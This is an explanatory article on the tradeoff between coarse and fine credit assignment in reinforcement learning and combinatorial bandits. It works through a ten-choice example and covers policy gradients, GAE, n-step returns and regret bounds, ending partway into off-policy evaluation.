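# The Granularity Tradeoff in Credit Assignment for Learning from Feedback

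## Credit assignment and the size of the unit that gets credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of a learner's choices led to its score. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The score often comes late and covers many choices at once. A chess program may make forty moves, most of them good, and then receive a single score for losing the game. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. It adds that the field still lacks a settled mathematical definition of credit.

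A learner can assign the same credit or blame to every step of an attempt, assign it to each step separately, or do something in between. Coarse credit usually reflects the goal accurately but is noisy. Fine credit is usually less noisy, but it depends on estimates or proxy measures that can be wrong.

The choice matters more now that language models produce much longer attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gathers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, dated January 2024 to July 2026. In 2022 and 2023, when developers mostly trained models on human preferences, a typical answer was about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. An answer to a hard competition math problem can now exceed 30,000. An agent, which is a model that works over many turns by calling tools and reading the results, often takes 10 to 100 turns and uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Each attempt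 usually gets one score at the end, for success or failure. If the mistake was a tool call at turn 3, dozens of sound turns after it get the same penalty.

### The ten-choice task

For example, a learner might face ten choices, each between a right and a wrong option, and pick the right option each time with probability $p$. No choice affects any other. A marker could return a mark for each choice, only the number right, or only a yes or no on whether all ten were right.

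When each of the ten choices gets its own mark, there is no credit left to assign. A total of seven is harder to use because one attempt doesn't show which three choices were wrong. The learner needs many attempts, with different choices going right and wrong, before a pattern appears. A yes-or-no score gives even less information, since a "no" can mean anything from nine right choices to none. A learner that guesses each choice correctly with probability $p = 0.5$ will get a "yes" about once in 1,024 attempts.

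The yes-or-no score also sets a different goal. Ten marks and a total both reward the average number right, $10p$. The yes-or-no score gives nothing for nine right out of ten, so it rewards the chance of a perfect attempt, $p^{10}$.

### Policy, return, value and advantage

In reinforcement learning, each choice is an *action*, and the *state* is the information the learner has when it acts. In this task, the state is the list of choices already made. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the learner uses to pick an action based on the state, and training changes this rule. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and the *return* is the total reward over a trajectory, or from a given step to its end.

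*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps these terms onto language models. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is one complete answer. All the randomness comes from the policy, because adding a given token to a given text has only one possible result. With agents, the environment can also add randomness, since a web page or a tool may respond differently from one run to the next.

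The *value function* gives the expected return from a state under the current policy. The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus the policy's average expected return in the same state.

When the score is the number of right answers, the learner can expect $(10-k)p$ more of them after $k$ choices. A right choice has an advantage of $1-p$ and a wrong one has an advantage of $-p$, regardless of its position among the ten.

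Under the yes-or-no score, the advantage of a choice depends on its position. The value after $k$ right choices and no wrong ones is $p^{10-k}$, and after any wrong choice it is zero. If $p = 0.8$, the value starts at 0.107, and a right first choice raises it to 0.134, an advantage of 0.027. A right tenth choice, following nine right ones, raises the value from 0.8 to 1, an advantage of 0.2. After a wrong choice, every later choice has an advantage of zero, because the attempt can no longer succeed.

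The advantage is only one way to measure credit. It compares an action with the policy's average and assumes the current policy is used for the remaining steps. Zhang points out that choosing a different comparison action, or a different policy for those steps, defines a different quantity, and warns against calling them all "credit" without specifying which one is meant.

The learner must estimate these numbers from its attempts. *Variance* is the part of an estimate's error that comes from chance, and it shrinks as more data is averaged. For example, if the learner gets the first choice wrong and the other nine right, its total of nine makes the first choice look good, but such accidents even out over many attempts. *Bias* is the part of the error that remains however much data is averaged. If a marker's answer key has a misprint for the fourth choice, the marker will mislead the learner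 about that choice in every attempt.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

The simplest way to turn credit into learning is the *policy gradient*. After an attempt, the learner raises the log-probability of each action it took in proportion to that action's credit. Negative credit lowers the log-probability instead. In symbols, the learner moves its parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

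where $c_t$ is the credit for the action at step $t$, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\nabla_\theta$ marks the parameter change that raises the log-probability fastest. In the most basic version, REINFORCE, every $c_t$ is the return of the whole trajectory. A right choice in a bad attempt then gets the same credit as the wrong choices around it. The method still works on average, because the luck of the other nine choices is unrelated to any one choice and cancels over many attempts.

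When all scores are positive, REINFORCE raises the probability of every choice in an attempt, including the wrong ones. Suppose that $p = 0.7$, the score is the number right, and an attempt gets four out of ten. The update makes all ten choices more likely, though by less than if the attempt had got nine. A *baseline* is a reference amount that the learner subtracts from the return before the update. With a baseline of 7, the expected score, the return of 4 becomes $4 - 7 = -3$, and the update makes all ten choices less likely. This includes the four right ones, but the baseline reduces the noise over many attempts.

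Subtracting a baseline adds no bias as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. The ten-choice task gives a short proof. Let the parameter for one choice be the log-odds of the right option. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ when the learner picks the right option and $-p$ when it picks the wrong one. A constant credit $b$ contributes, on average,

$$p\,(1-p)\,b + (1-p)(-p)\,b = 0.$$

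For language models, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes two baselines that need no extra network: the running average of all past scores, and the average score of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. A learner can also use an estimate of the current state's value as the baseline, which makes the credit an estimate of the action's advantage.

### Three meanings of granularity

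The word "granularity" can refer to three separate design choices. *Feedback granularity* is how often a score arrives: once per trajectory, once per segment (a run of consecutive steps that counts as one unit) or once per step. *Credit granularity* is the size of the unit that receives its own learning signal, whatever the granularity of the feedback. *Action length* is how much behaviour the policy commits to in one decision. The ten-choice task allows several combinations:

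| Method | A score arrives | Unit that gets its own credit | One action |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE on the number right | once, at the end | the whole attempt | one choice |
| Credit from changes in estimated value | once, at the end | each choice | one choice |
| Ten marks, added up before the update | after every choice | the whole attempt | one choice |
| A pick among 1,024 complete answer sheets | once, at the end | the whole attempt | all ten choices |

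Language model training commonly distinguishes two kinds of feedback by granularity. An *outcome reward* is a score for only the final result of a trajectory, while a *process reward* is a score for its intermediate steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applied both to school mathematics. A program provided the outcome feedback by comparing the final number with the reference answer. Human annotators provided the process feedback by marking the first step with a major mistake in each worked solution. Earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The two kinds of feedback can differ for the same solution because a faulty derivation sometimes ends in the right number.

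A single final score can be enough to give each step its own credit. *TRACE* (2026) presents a method for agents whose environment gives no reward until the end. The method estimates the value of the state before and after each turn and credits the turn with the change. It adds this to a signal from the final score that applies to the whole trajectory. In the yes-or-no version of the ten-choice task, with $p = 0.8$ and exact values, an attempt might go right nine times and wrong on the tenth. The value changes then give the first choice a credit of $+0.027$, rising to $+0.16$ for the ninth, and give the tenth $-0.8$. The ten credits sum to $-0.107$, which is the final score of zero minus the starting value. A real learner must estimate the values, however, and errors in those estimates become errors in the credit. Process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, are another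 source of fine-grained credit.

In an experiment on agents, *ProCredit* (2026) varies only the granularity of credit, assigning the same signal of task progress to whole trajectories, milestones, single turns or single tokens. The token version spreads each turn's progress reward evenly over its tokens, so each token's return includes only the share of that reward still to come. This divides the same reward more finely without any token-level information from the environment.

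Action length is easy to confuse with credit granularity because "action" can mean several things for a language model. Yang and colleagues treat a single token as an action, while Uesato and colleagues treat each reasoning step as one. For agents, Zhang treats the model's complete response in a turn as the action. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the action should be the complete answer because the true reward applies only to complete answers.

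That last view turns the task into a *bandit*, a task in which each decision is scored at once and has no later effects. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The ten-choice task is a series of ten bandit decisions if every choice is marked as it is made. If there is only one score at the end, the individual choices are not bandit decisions, but the task is a bandit if the learner picks a complete answer sheet in a single action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws the same contrast for language models, between a token-level view and a bandit view of the same scored answer.

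On its own, the change of view can make no difference to learning. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is their sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that. If every token gets the same return minus the same baseline, the token-level update and the whole-answer update are identical. They come apart once credit varies within the answer, for instance because the baseline is a value estimate that changes as the text grows. The bandit view has no room for such an estimate, since it contains no states between the prompt and the finished answer.

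Longer actions also prevent the policy from responding to anything that happens partway through. This doesn't matter in the ten-choice task, because no new information arrives between choices. But an agent that committed to ten tool calls in advance could not use the result of the first to choose the second. Options, an older idea from reinforcement learning, address this by letting an extended action run its own policy until a stopping condition is met.

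## How coarse credit adds variance and fine credit adds bias

We can calculate exactly how much noise coarse credit adds in the ten-choice task. Suppose the learner picks the right option with probability $p = 0.5$ on each choice, and the score is the number of right choices. Each choice's parameter is again the log-odds of the right option. The true gradient, the rate at which the expected score rises with this parameter, is $p(1-p) = 0.25$ for every choice.

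### Noise from the other nine choices

The learner can estimate the gradient by crediting each choice with the total score, minus a baseline of 5. Let $S$ be the number right, and let $x$ be 1 if a particular choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. One attempt then gives the estimate

$$g = (S-5)(x-0.5).$$

The term $S-5$ is the sum of this choice's own deviation from its average, $x-0.5$, and the combined deviation of the other nine, $W$. The estimate is therefore

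$$g = (x-0.5)^2 + (x-0.5)\,W = 0.25 + (x-0.5)\,W.$$

The first part is always 0.25, because $x-0.5$ is either $0.5$ or $-0.5$. The second part averages zero, but $W$ has a variance of $9 \times 0.25 = 2.25$, so the second part has a variance of $0.25 \times 2.25 = 0.5625$. All of the noise therefore comes from the other nine choices, and its standard deviation, 0.75, is three times the gradient. After a single attempt, the update moves the parameter in the right direction half of the time, in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time, and otherwise not at all.

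If each choice gets credit only for its own mark, minus 0.5, then $W$ drops out and every attempt gives exactly 0.25. The noise disappears completely only at $p = 0.5$. At a success rate of 0.8 per choice, the variance is 0.058 when each choice gets credit for its own mark and 0.288 when it gets credit for the total.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes the same split for language models. When every token gets the credit of the whole answer, each token's update contains its own contribution plus "aliased credit" from all the other tokens. The split assumes that an answer's credit is the sum of separate token contributions. This assumption holds when the score is the number of correct choices, but not when the score is yes or no, because the value of one choice then depends on the others.

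A learner that sees each mark as it arrives can use the order of events to remove part of the noise. A choice cannot affect earlier marks, so the learner can credit it with only the sum of its own mark and later ones, minus the expected value of that sum. For choice number $t$, the noise then comes from the $10-t$ choices after it, and the variance is $0.0625\,(10-t)$. The variance stays at 0.5625 for the first choice but falls to 0.25 for the sixth and zero for the tenth. The average over the ten choices is 0.281, half the original variance.

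*AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) retracts a podcast claim that treating each token of a language model's output as an action raises the variance. With rewards for each token, the token-level method has lower variance because it can leave out rewards from before the token. This advantage disappears if the reward arrives only as a total at the end, because every token then comes before the entire reward.

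The order of events is only one way to tell which rewards a choice can affect. Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh (2021), in *Factored Policy Gradients*, generalise the idea to any map of which actions influence which rewards, and credit each action only with the rewards linked to it. In the ten-choice task, such a map would link each choice to its own mark. They prove that this adds no bias if the map is correct. The estimate can become biased if the map omits a real link.

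### A fine scorer with an error

Suppose a scorer marks each choice separately but gives a correct fourth choice 0.7 of a mark instead of 1. With a matching baseline of 0.35, the gradient estimate for that choice is always 0.175 instead of 0.25, so the bias is 0.075 and its square is 0.005625. The coarse estimate has no bias, and averaging over $N$ attempts reduces its variance to $0.5625/N$.

The usual way to compare such estimates is by mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. The two are equal when

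$$N = \frac{0.5625}{0.005625} = 100.$$

The flawed fine scorer gives a better estimate than the total until about 100 attempts, after which the total is better. The squared error of the coarse estimate, which uses the total, is ten times that of the fine estimate after 10 attempts and a tenth of it after 1,000.

More generally, suppose the coarse estimate has variance $V_c$ per attempt, and the fine estimate has a smaller variance $V_f$ and a bias $b$. The two are equally accurate after $N = (V_c - V_f)/b^2$ attempts, and the fine estimate is more accurate before that point. Halving the bias quadruples $N$. The best granularity therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the scorer.

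The crossover at 100 attempts applies only to the fourth choice. The fine scorer is still exact on the other nine, while the total is noisy for all ten, so adding up the squared errors for all ten choices moves the crossover to 1,000 attempts.

Squared error is also a poor measure of how much harm a bias does. An estimate of 0.175 still has the right sign, so the learner improves on the fourth choice, only more slowly. If the scorer rewarded the wrong option, the estimate would be $-0.25$. The total would then be more accurate from the third attempt on, and a learner that trained on the fine scorer would keep getting worse at the fourth choice. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) calls bias "more pernicious" than variance because it can lead a learner to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

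The learner can also mix the two estimates. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the best weight for the fine one:

$$w^* = \frac{M_c - \chi}{M_c + M_f - 2\chi},$$

where $M_c$ and $M_f$ are the mean squared errors of the coarse and fine estimates, and $\chi$ is the average product of their errors. If the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the nearest end of the range is best. In the example, $\chi$ is zero. After 100 attempts the formula gives equal weights, and the mixture has half the squared error of either estimate alone. After 10 attempts, the fine scorer should get 91 per cent of the weight, and after 1,000 only 9 per cent.

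The paper tests mixtures of whole-attempt and single-step credit on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, using a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Whole-attempt credit alone gave a success rate of 85.9 per cent, and step credit alone gave 84.6 per cent. All three fixed mixtures did better than either alone, and equal weights did best of the three at 93.1 per cent. An adaptive version, which gave step credit more weight where the model's response was more surprising, reached 96.9 per cent. Shuffling those weights among the steps of each attempt reduced success to 88.5 per cent. The adaptive result comes from the best checkpoint of one training run, so its lead over equal weights is less certain than the benefit of mixing.

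In practice, $N$ is usually much smaller than the total number of training attempts, because the gradient changes whenever the policy does and older attempts gradually become less relevant. A biased, low-variance estimate can therefore remain the better one throughout training. Spooner and colleagues observed this in a simulated three-by-three grid of traffic lights. They credited each light only with delays on the streets directly connected to it, although a light can also affect traffic further away. The policy learned faster and ended up better than when they used the delay of the whole network. In a larger grid, performance fell steadily as they credited each light with delays further away. Their explanation is that, with a fixed learning rate, noise keeps pushing the policy away from the optimum, so a large reduction in noise can outweigh a small bias.

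### Settings between coarse and fine credit

Reinforcement learning has long had methods that set the balance with a single number. They combine observed rewards with an estimated value function $V$. The basic quantity is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward after the action at step $t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The TD error measures how much better or worse things went in one step than the value function predicted.

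An *n-step return* adds up the next $n$ observed rewards and uses the value function for everything after them:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}).$$

With $n = 1$, the learner relies on the value function after a single reward, so errors in $V$ can cause a large bias. If $n$ reaches the end of the attempt, the learner uses the actual return, which has no bias from $V$ but includes the randomness of every later step.

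Daley, White and Machado (2024), in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, model how fast this noise grows. If every TD error has variance $\kappa$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance without discounting is

$$(1-\rho)\,n\kappa + \rho\,n^2\kappa.$$

The variance grows in proportion to $n$ when the TD errors are uncorrelated, as in the ten-choice task with exact values, and in proportion to $n^2$ when they are perfectly correlated.

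Instead of choosing one $n$, the learner can average over all of them. The *λ-return* does this with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)}.$$

TD(λ), which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, moves each state's value estimate towards this average. It uses the one-step return at $\lambda = 0$ and the full return at $\lambda = 1$.

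Averaging also reduces noise. Daley and colleagues prove that a λ-return has lower variance than an n-step return with the same worst-case bias, unless the TD errors are perfectly correlated. Without discounting, $\lambda = 0.9$ corresponds to $n = 10$. In a long task with uncorrelated TD errors, the variance is $10\kappa$ for the 10-step return and about $5.3\kappa$ for the λ-return.

*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) applies the same weighting to the credit for actions. Schulman and colleagues define the estimated advantage as

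$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, an action gets credit only for the immediate TD error, while at $\lambda = 1$ it gets the whole return from that step on, minus $V(s_t)$. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for language models with a learned value for every token.

The ten-choice task shows what the intermediate settings do. Suppose the value estimate is 0.15 too low after a right first choice and 0.15 too high after a wrong one, but is otherwise exact. At $\lambda = 0$, this understates the worth of the first choice by 30 per cent, the same error as that of the flawed scorer. For other values of $\lambda$, with no discounting, the bias in the gradient shrinks to $0.075\,(1-\lambda)$. The variance per attempt grows to $0.0625\,(\lambda^2 + \lambda^4 + \dots + \lambda^{18})$,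 with one term for each later choice. The table gives the resulting mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000:

| λ | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | **3.5** | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 11.1 | **1.3** | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 22.7 | 2.3 | **0.28** |
| 1 | 56.3 | 5.6 | 0.56 |

An intermediate $\lambda$ is best in every column. The best $\lambda$ rises with the amount of data because averaging reduces the noise but not the value function's error.

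Schulman and colleagues also found intermediate settings best in most of their tests. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, learning was fastest with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.98. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the best values were between 0.96 and 0.99. The one-step setting, $\lambda = 0$, performed poorly because of its bias. When the robot had to stand up from the floor, $\lambda = 0.96$ and $\lambda = 1$ did about equally well.

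Lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ also reduces variance, but it adds a different kind of bias. A $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only through errors in the value function, while a $\gamma$ below 1 makes the learner undervalue delayed effects even if its value function is perfect. Consistent with this, Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\gamma$ was closer to 1 than the best $\lambda$.

### Changing the setting during learning

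The table applies to a value function that never improves. In practice, the learner usually trains the value function on the same attempts, so the best setting changes over time. *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates* (Kearns and Singh, 2000) analyses this for a fixed policy. In each phase of learning, the learner samples $n$ new trajectories from every state and replaces that state's value estimate with the average of their $k$-step returns, where $k$ is the number of observed rewards in each return. Every reward lies between $-1$ and $1$.

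Let $\Delta_t$ be the largest error in any state's value after phase $t$. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$\Delta_t \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/\epsilon)}{n}} + \gamma^k \Delta_{t-1}.$$

The first term bounds the noise in the $k$ observed rewards, and it grows with $k$. The second is the error that carries over from the previous value estimates, and it shrinks as $k$ grows. A large $k$ therefore removes the initial error quickly but leaves more noise.

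Kearns and Singh plot the bound for $n = 3{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, with a starting error of 1. After one phase, the bound is 0.95 for $k = 1$ and 0.79 for $k = 10$. After many phases, it approaches 0.48 for $k = 1$ and 0.68 for $k = 10$. The learner should therefore start with a large $k$, while its value estimates are poor, and reduce $k$ as they improve. The same argument applies to $\lambda$.

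They tested this on a ring of five states, where the process usually moves one state clockwise and sometimes stays put. As the bound predicts, larger values of $k$ reduced the error faster but left a larger final error. A decreasing schedule did better than any fixed $k$ they tried. The test was small, and they derived the schedule from learning curves on the same problem. Singh and Dayan (1998), in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves for Temporal Difference Learning*, had earlier calculated exact bias and variance curves for particular processes and conjectured some of these results from them.

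The recommended schedule moves from coarse to fine credit, but in the calculation with the flawed scorer, more data favoured coarser credit. The results differ because the data improve the scorer only in the first case. If the scorer's error is fixed, more attempts reduce the noise of the coarse estimate but not the bias of the fine one, so the coarse estimate eventually becomes more accurate. If the learner trains its value function as it goes, the bias of fine credit shrinks too. Each of Kearns and Singh's phases also starts with new trajectories, so the noise of long returns never averages out across phases.

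Their bound does not cover a policy that changes during training. A value function that was accurate for the old policy may be wrong for the new one, so the learner may need to rely more on observed rewards again.

### When finer units need more data

Fine credit can also be noisy. Daley and colleagues describe a task in which every reward is zero and the value function starts with random numbers. The full return is always zero, so it has no variance, while the one-step return varies with the random values. This case is unusual. A more common problem arises when a learner divides behaviour into very small units, because each unit has only a small effect on the result.

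He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, calculate the cost for language models. Their method measures the credit of a piece of text by sampling. The model completes the answer $N$ times from just before the piece and $N$ times from just after it, and the credit is the difference in the share of correct answers. The variance of this difference is at most $1/(2N)$, whether the piece is a token or a whole paragraph. To get the sign of a true difference $\Delta$ right with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, it is enough to have

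$$N \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

If a reasoning step has $m$ tokens and its effect $\Delta$ is spread evenly over them, each token has an effect of $\Delta/m$. Estimating one token's credit then takes on the order of $m^2$ times as many samples as estimating the whole step's. Suppose a step of 20 tokens raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, so that each token contributes half a percentage point. For an error probability of 5 per cent, the formula gives 738 completions from each point for the step, but about 295,000 for one token. There are also 20 times as many tokens as steps to assess, so the number of completions needed for a whole answer rises by a factor of $m^3$, or 8,000.

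The noise can be substantial even for whole steps. He and Li measured the effects of 30,000 steps from a small model's solutions to math problems, using 128 completions per estimate. The average effect of a step was $+0.032$ in successful solutions and $-0.021$ in failed ones. The standard deviation of a single estimate can be as high as 0.06. Such estimates are precise enough to average over thousands of steps, but too noisy to detect an effect of 0.03 in one step.

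This argument assumes that the effect is spread over many tokens. If one wrong digit ruins a calculation, that token has about as large an effect as the whole step, so finding the sign of its effect takes no more completions than finding the sign of the step's. The argument also assumes that each token's effect is estimated separately from new samples. A trained value function can pool evidence from similar texts and so needs fewer samples per token, but its errors reintroduce bias.

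The second objection He and Li raise to token-level credit doesn't depend on the number of samples. The same word can be split into different tokens, and each split can distribute the credit differently. The token credits always add up to the change in value over the whole step, so the step's credit stays the same.

Control tasks have a similar problem when a robot acts at shorter intervals. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that the effect of a single action shrinks in proportion to the time step. If the errors in the value estimates don't shrink as well, they soon outweigh the differences between actions, and the learner can no longer tell which action is better. They instead learn the advantage divided by the time step, which doesn't shrink toward zero as the time step does.

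Policy gradients can also become noisier in absolute terms. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) proves that when the return stays random even if the actions are fixed, the variance of the basic policy gradient is at least proportional to $1/h$, where $h$ is the time step. Halving the step therefore doubles this lower bound. A shorter step means more separate random actions, and each adds a term that contains the same noisy return. These results concern shorter actions, whereas He and Li keep the model's actions the same and change only the unit of credit.

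Finer measurement can also use up a limited data budget. Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation*, consider a system that changes continuously, with costs that build up over time. The learner estimates the expected total cost of a fixed policy from $B$ measurements, spaced $h$ apart. Frequent measurements follow each trajectory more closely but leave enough data for fewer trajectories. For linear systems with random disturbances and quadratic costs, the mean squared error is approximately

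$$c_1 h^2 + \frac{c_2}{hB},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the system. The first term is the squared bias from wide spacing, and the second is the variance from having few trajectories. The best spacing is proportional to $B^{-1/3}$, so a learner with eight times as much data should measure twice as often. In their simplest case, a budget of 1,000 measurements is best spent on about 87 trajectories with 11 or 12 measurements each. Simulations of nonlinear robot-control tasks showed a similar tradeoff.

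## Bandits with one total score or a score for each part

The noise calculated so far came from particular estimators, and a better learner can avoid some of it. In the ten-choice task, with the number right as the score, a learner can change one choice at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. After at most eleven attempts, it knows every right answer. This works because a right choice always earns the same mark. If the marks vary at random, even the best learner does worse when it sees only the total than when it sees each mark, and researchers studying *combinatorial bandits* have worked out how much worse.

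In each round of a combinatorial bandit, the learner picks $k$ components out of $d$, subject to fixed rules about which sets are allowed. Each component has a loss between 0 and 1 that can change from round to round, and the learner's total loss is the sum over the components it picked. A standard example is a daily trip across a road network, where the components are road segments, an allowed set is a route, and the losses are delays. With *semi-bandit feedback*, the learner sees the delay on each segment it used. With the coarser *full-bandit feedback*, it sees only the total. Choosing one segment doesn't change the delay on another, whereas in a sequential task with one score per episode, early actions can change everything that follows.

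### The cost of seeing only the total

*Regret* is the learner's expected total loss over $T$ rounds, minus the loss of the best single set it could have picked every time:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{A}\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[L_t(A_t) - L_t(A)\big].$$

Here $L_t(A)$ is the total loss of set $A$ in round $t$, $A_t$ is the set the learner picked, and the maximum runs over all allowed sets. The *minimax* regret is what the best algorithm suffers on the hardest task. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

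$$k^{3/2}\sqrt{dT} \ \text{ with only the total,} \qquad \sqrt{kdT} \ \text{ with a loss for each part.}$$

The first rate was in doubt until *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2017) proved a lower bound that matched the regret of the known algorithms. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the optimal rate was $k\sqrt{dT}$.

The two rates differ by a factor of $k$. Suppose a road network has five stages in a row, and each stage offers four alternatives of two segments each. The network then has 40 segments and 1,024 routes, and every route has ten segments, so $k = 10$. For 10,000 trips, the formulas give a regret of 2,000 if the learner sees the delay on each segment and 20,000 if it sees only the total. The formulas leave out constants, so only the ratio of ten means much. Regret per trip falls with the square root of the number of trips, so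 a learner that sees only totals needs about 100 times as many trips to reach the same regret per trip.

A simple algorithm comes close to the better rate when the losses follow a fixed distribution. Kveton, Ashkan and colleagues (2015), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, analyse a learner that maximises rewards instead of minimising losses. For each component, it adds a margin of $\sqrt{1.5 \log t / s}$ to the average reward so far, where $s$ is the number of times it has seen that component. It then picks the allowed set with the highest sum. The margin is larger for components the learner has seen less often, so it keeps trying them until it has enough evidence.

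### Why the noise in a total grows so fast

To prove their lower bound, Cohen and colleagues build a task from $k$ separate bandit problems with $n = d/k$ options each. In every round, the learner picks one option in each problem and sees only the sum of the $k$ losses. Each problem has one hidden best option with an average loss of $1/2 - \epsilon$, and all its other options have an average loss of $1/2$. The environment also draws one random number per round, with variance $\sigma^2$, and adds it to every loss.

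Because the $k$ noise terms are identical, they cannot cancel. Their sum has variance $k^2\sigma^2$, while independent noise would give only $k\sigma^2$. To notice that an option is better by $\epsilon$, the learner must try it on the order of $(k\sigma/\epsilon)^2$ times. Cohen and colleagues set $\epsilon = \sigma\sqrt{kd/(4T)}$, which makes this number $4T/n$. But $T$ rounds shared among $n$ options leave only $T/n$ for each. They prove that the learner then misses the best option in at least a quarter of the rounds on average. It loses $\epsilon$ each time, in each of the $k$ problems, so its regret is at least

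$$k \cdot \frac{T}{4} \cdot \epsilon = \frac{\sigma}{8}\,k^{3/2}\sqrt{dT}.$$

With independent noise, the same argument gives the conjectured $k\sqrt{dT}$. A learner that sees each segment's delay can remove the shared noise by subtracting one delay from another on the same trip.

*Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback* (Wen, 2025) points out that the factor of $k$ matches the ratio of observations per round, since the learner sees one number with totals and $k$ with semi-bandit feedback. However, $k$ times as much data usually reduces regret by only a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, and the shared noise accounts for the other $\sqrt{k}$.

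The gap also shrinks when the learner has fewer sets to choose from. *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Maiti, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies routes when the learner sees only totals. If each segment can have a loss of up to 1, the paper's bound becomes $k\sqrt{dT\log N}$ for $N$ routes, again up to logarithmic factors in $d$. With 1,024 routes of ten segments, the base-2 logarithm is 10 and the bound equals the general rate.

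Their algorithm also derives fine credit from coarse feedback without a separate value function. Apart from constants, it credits each segment on the route with the trip's total delay divided by the probability of using that segment. It credits each junction with the negative of the total delay divided by the probability of passing through that junction. On average, the credits for a segment and the junction before it add up to the expected total delay of trips that use the segment minus that of trips that reach the junction. This is the segment's advantage with the sign reversed, because a shorter delay is better. These estimates compare routes without bias, but they become very large when a probability is small. Maiti and colleagues therefore add a small number to each denominator, which introduces some bias but makes very high regret unlikely.

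A learner can also waste fine feedback by adding it up. In *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation*, Qin and Zhang (2026) consider a learner that recommends $k$ items and trains a model to predict the reward of each. Their regret bound for training on the separate rewards is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ than the bound for a similar algorithm that trains on the totals. For ten items the factor is about 3.2. Both are upper bounds, so the actual difference on a given task may be smaller.

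When only totals are available, a learner can combine coarse and fine estimates. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds two gradient estimates. One uses the observed total cost and is unbiased but noisy. The other uses a model of each component's cost, which the learner fits to past totals, and its bias shrinks as the model improves. With total-cost feedback, the combination had lower average regret than standard contextual-bandit methods on all four of the paper's benchmarks. It also beat linear Thompson sampling, a strong method for additive rewards, on three of the four.

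### Estimating a new policy from old slates

Many systems have large records of past choices but can't freely experiment with new ones. A search engine or shop, for example, shows a *slate*, a list of items that fills $\ell$ slots, and records one reward for the whole page. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate how well a new policy would perform without running it.

The standard method, *inverse propensity scoring*, gives more weight to slates that the new policy would show more often than the old one did:

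$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(s_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(s_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for slate $s_i$ in context $x_i$ (such as a search query), $\mu$ is the old policy, and $\pi$ is the new one. The estimate is unbiased if the old policy has some chance of showing each slate that the new one might show.

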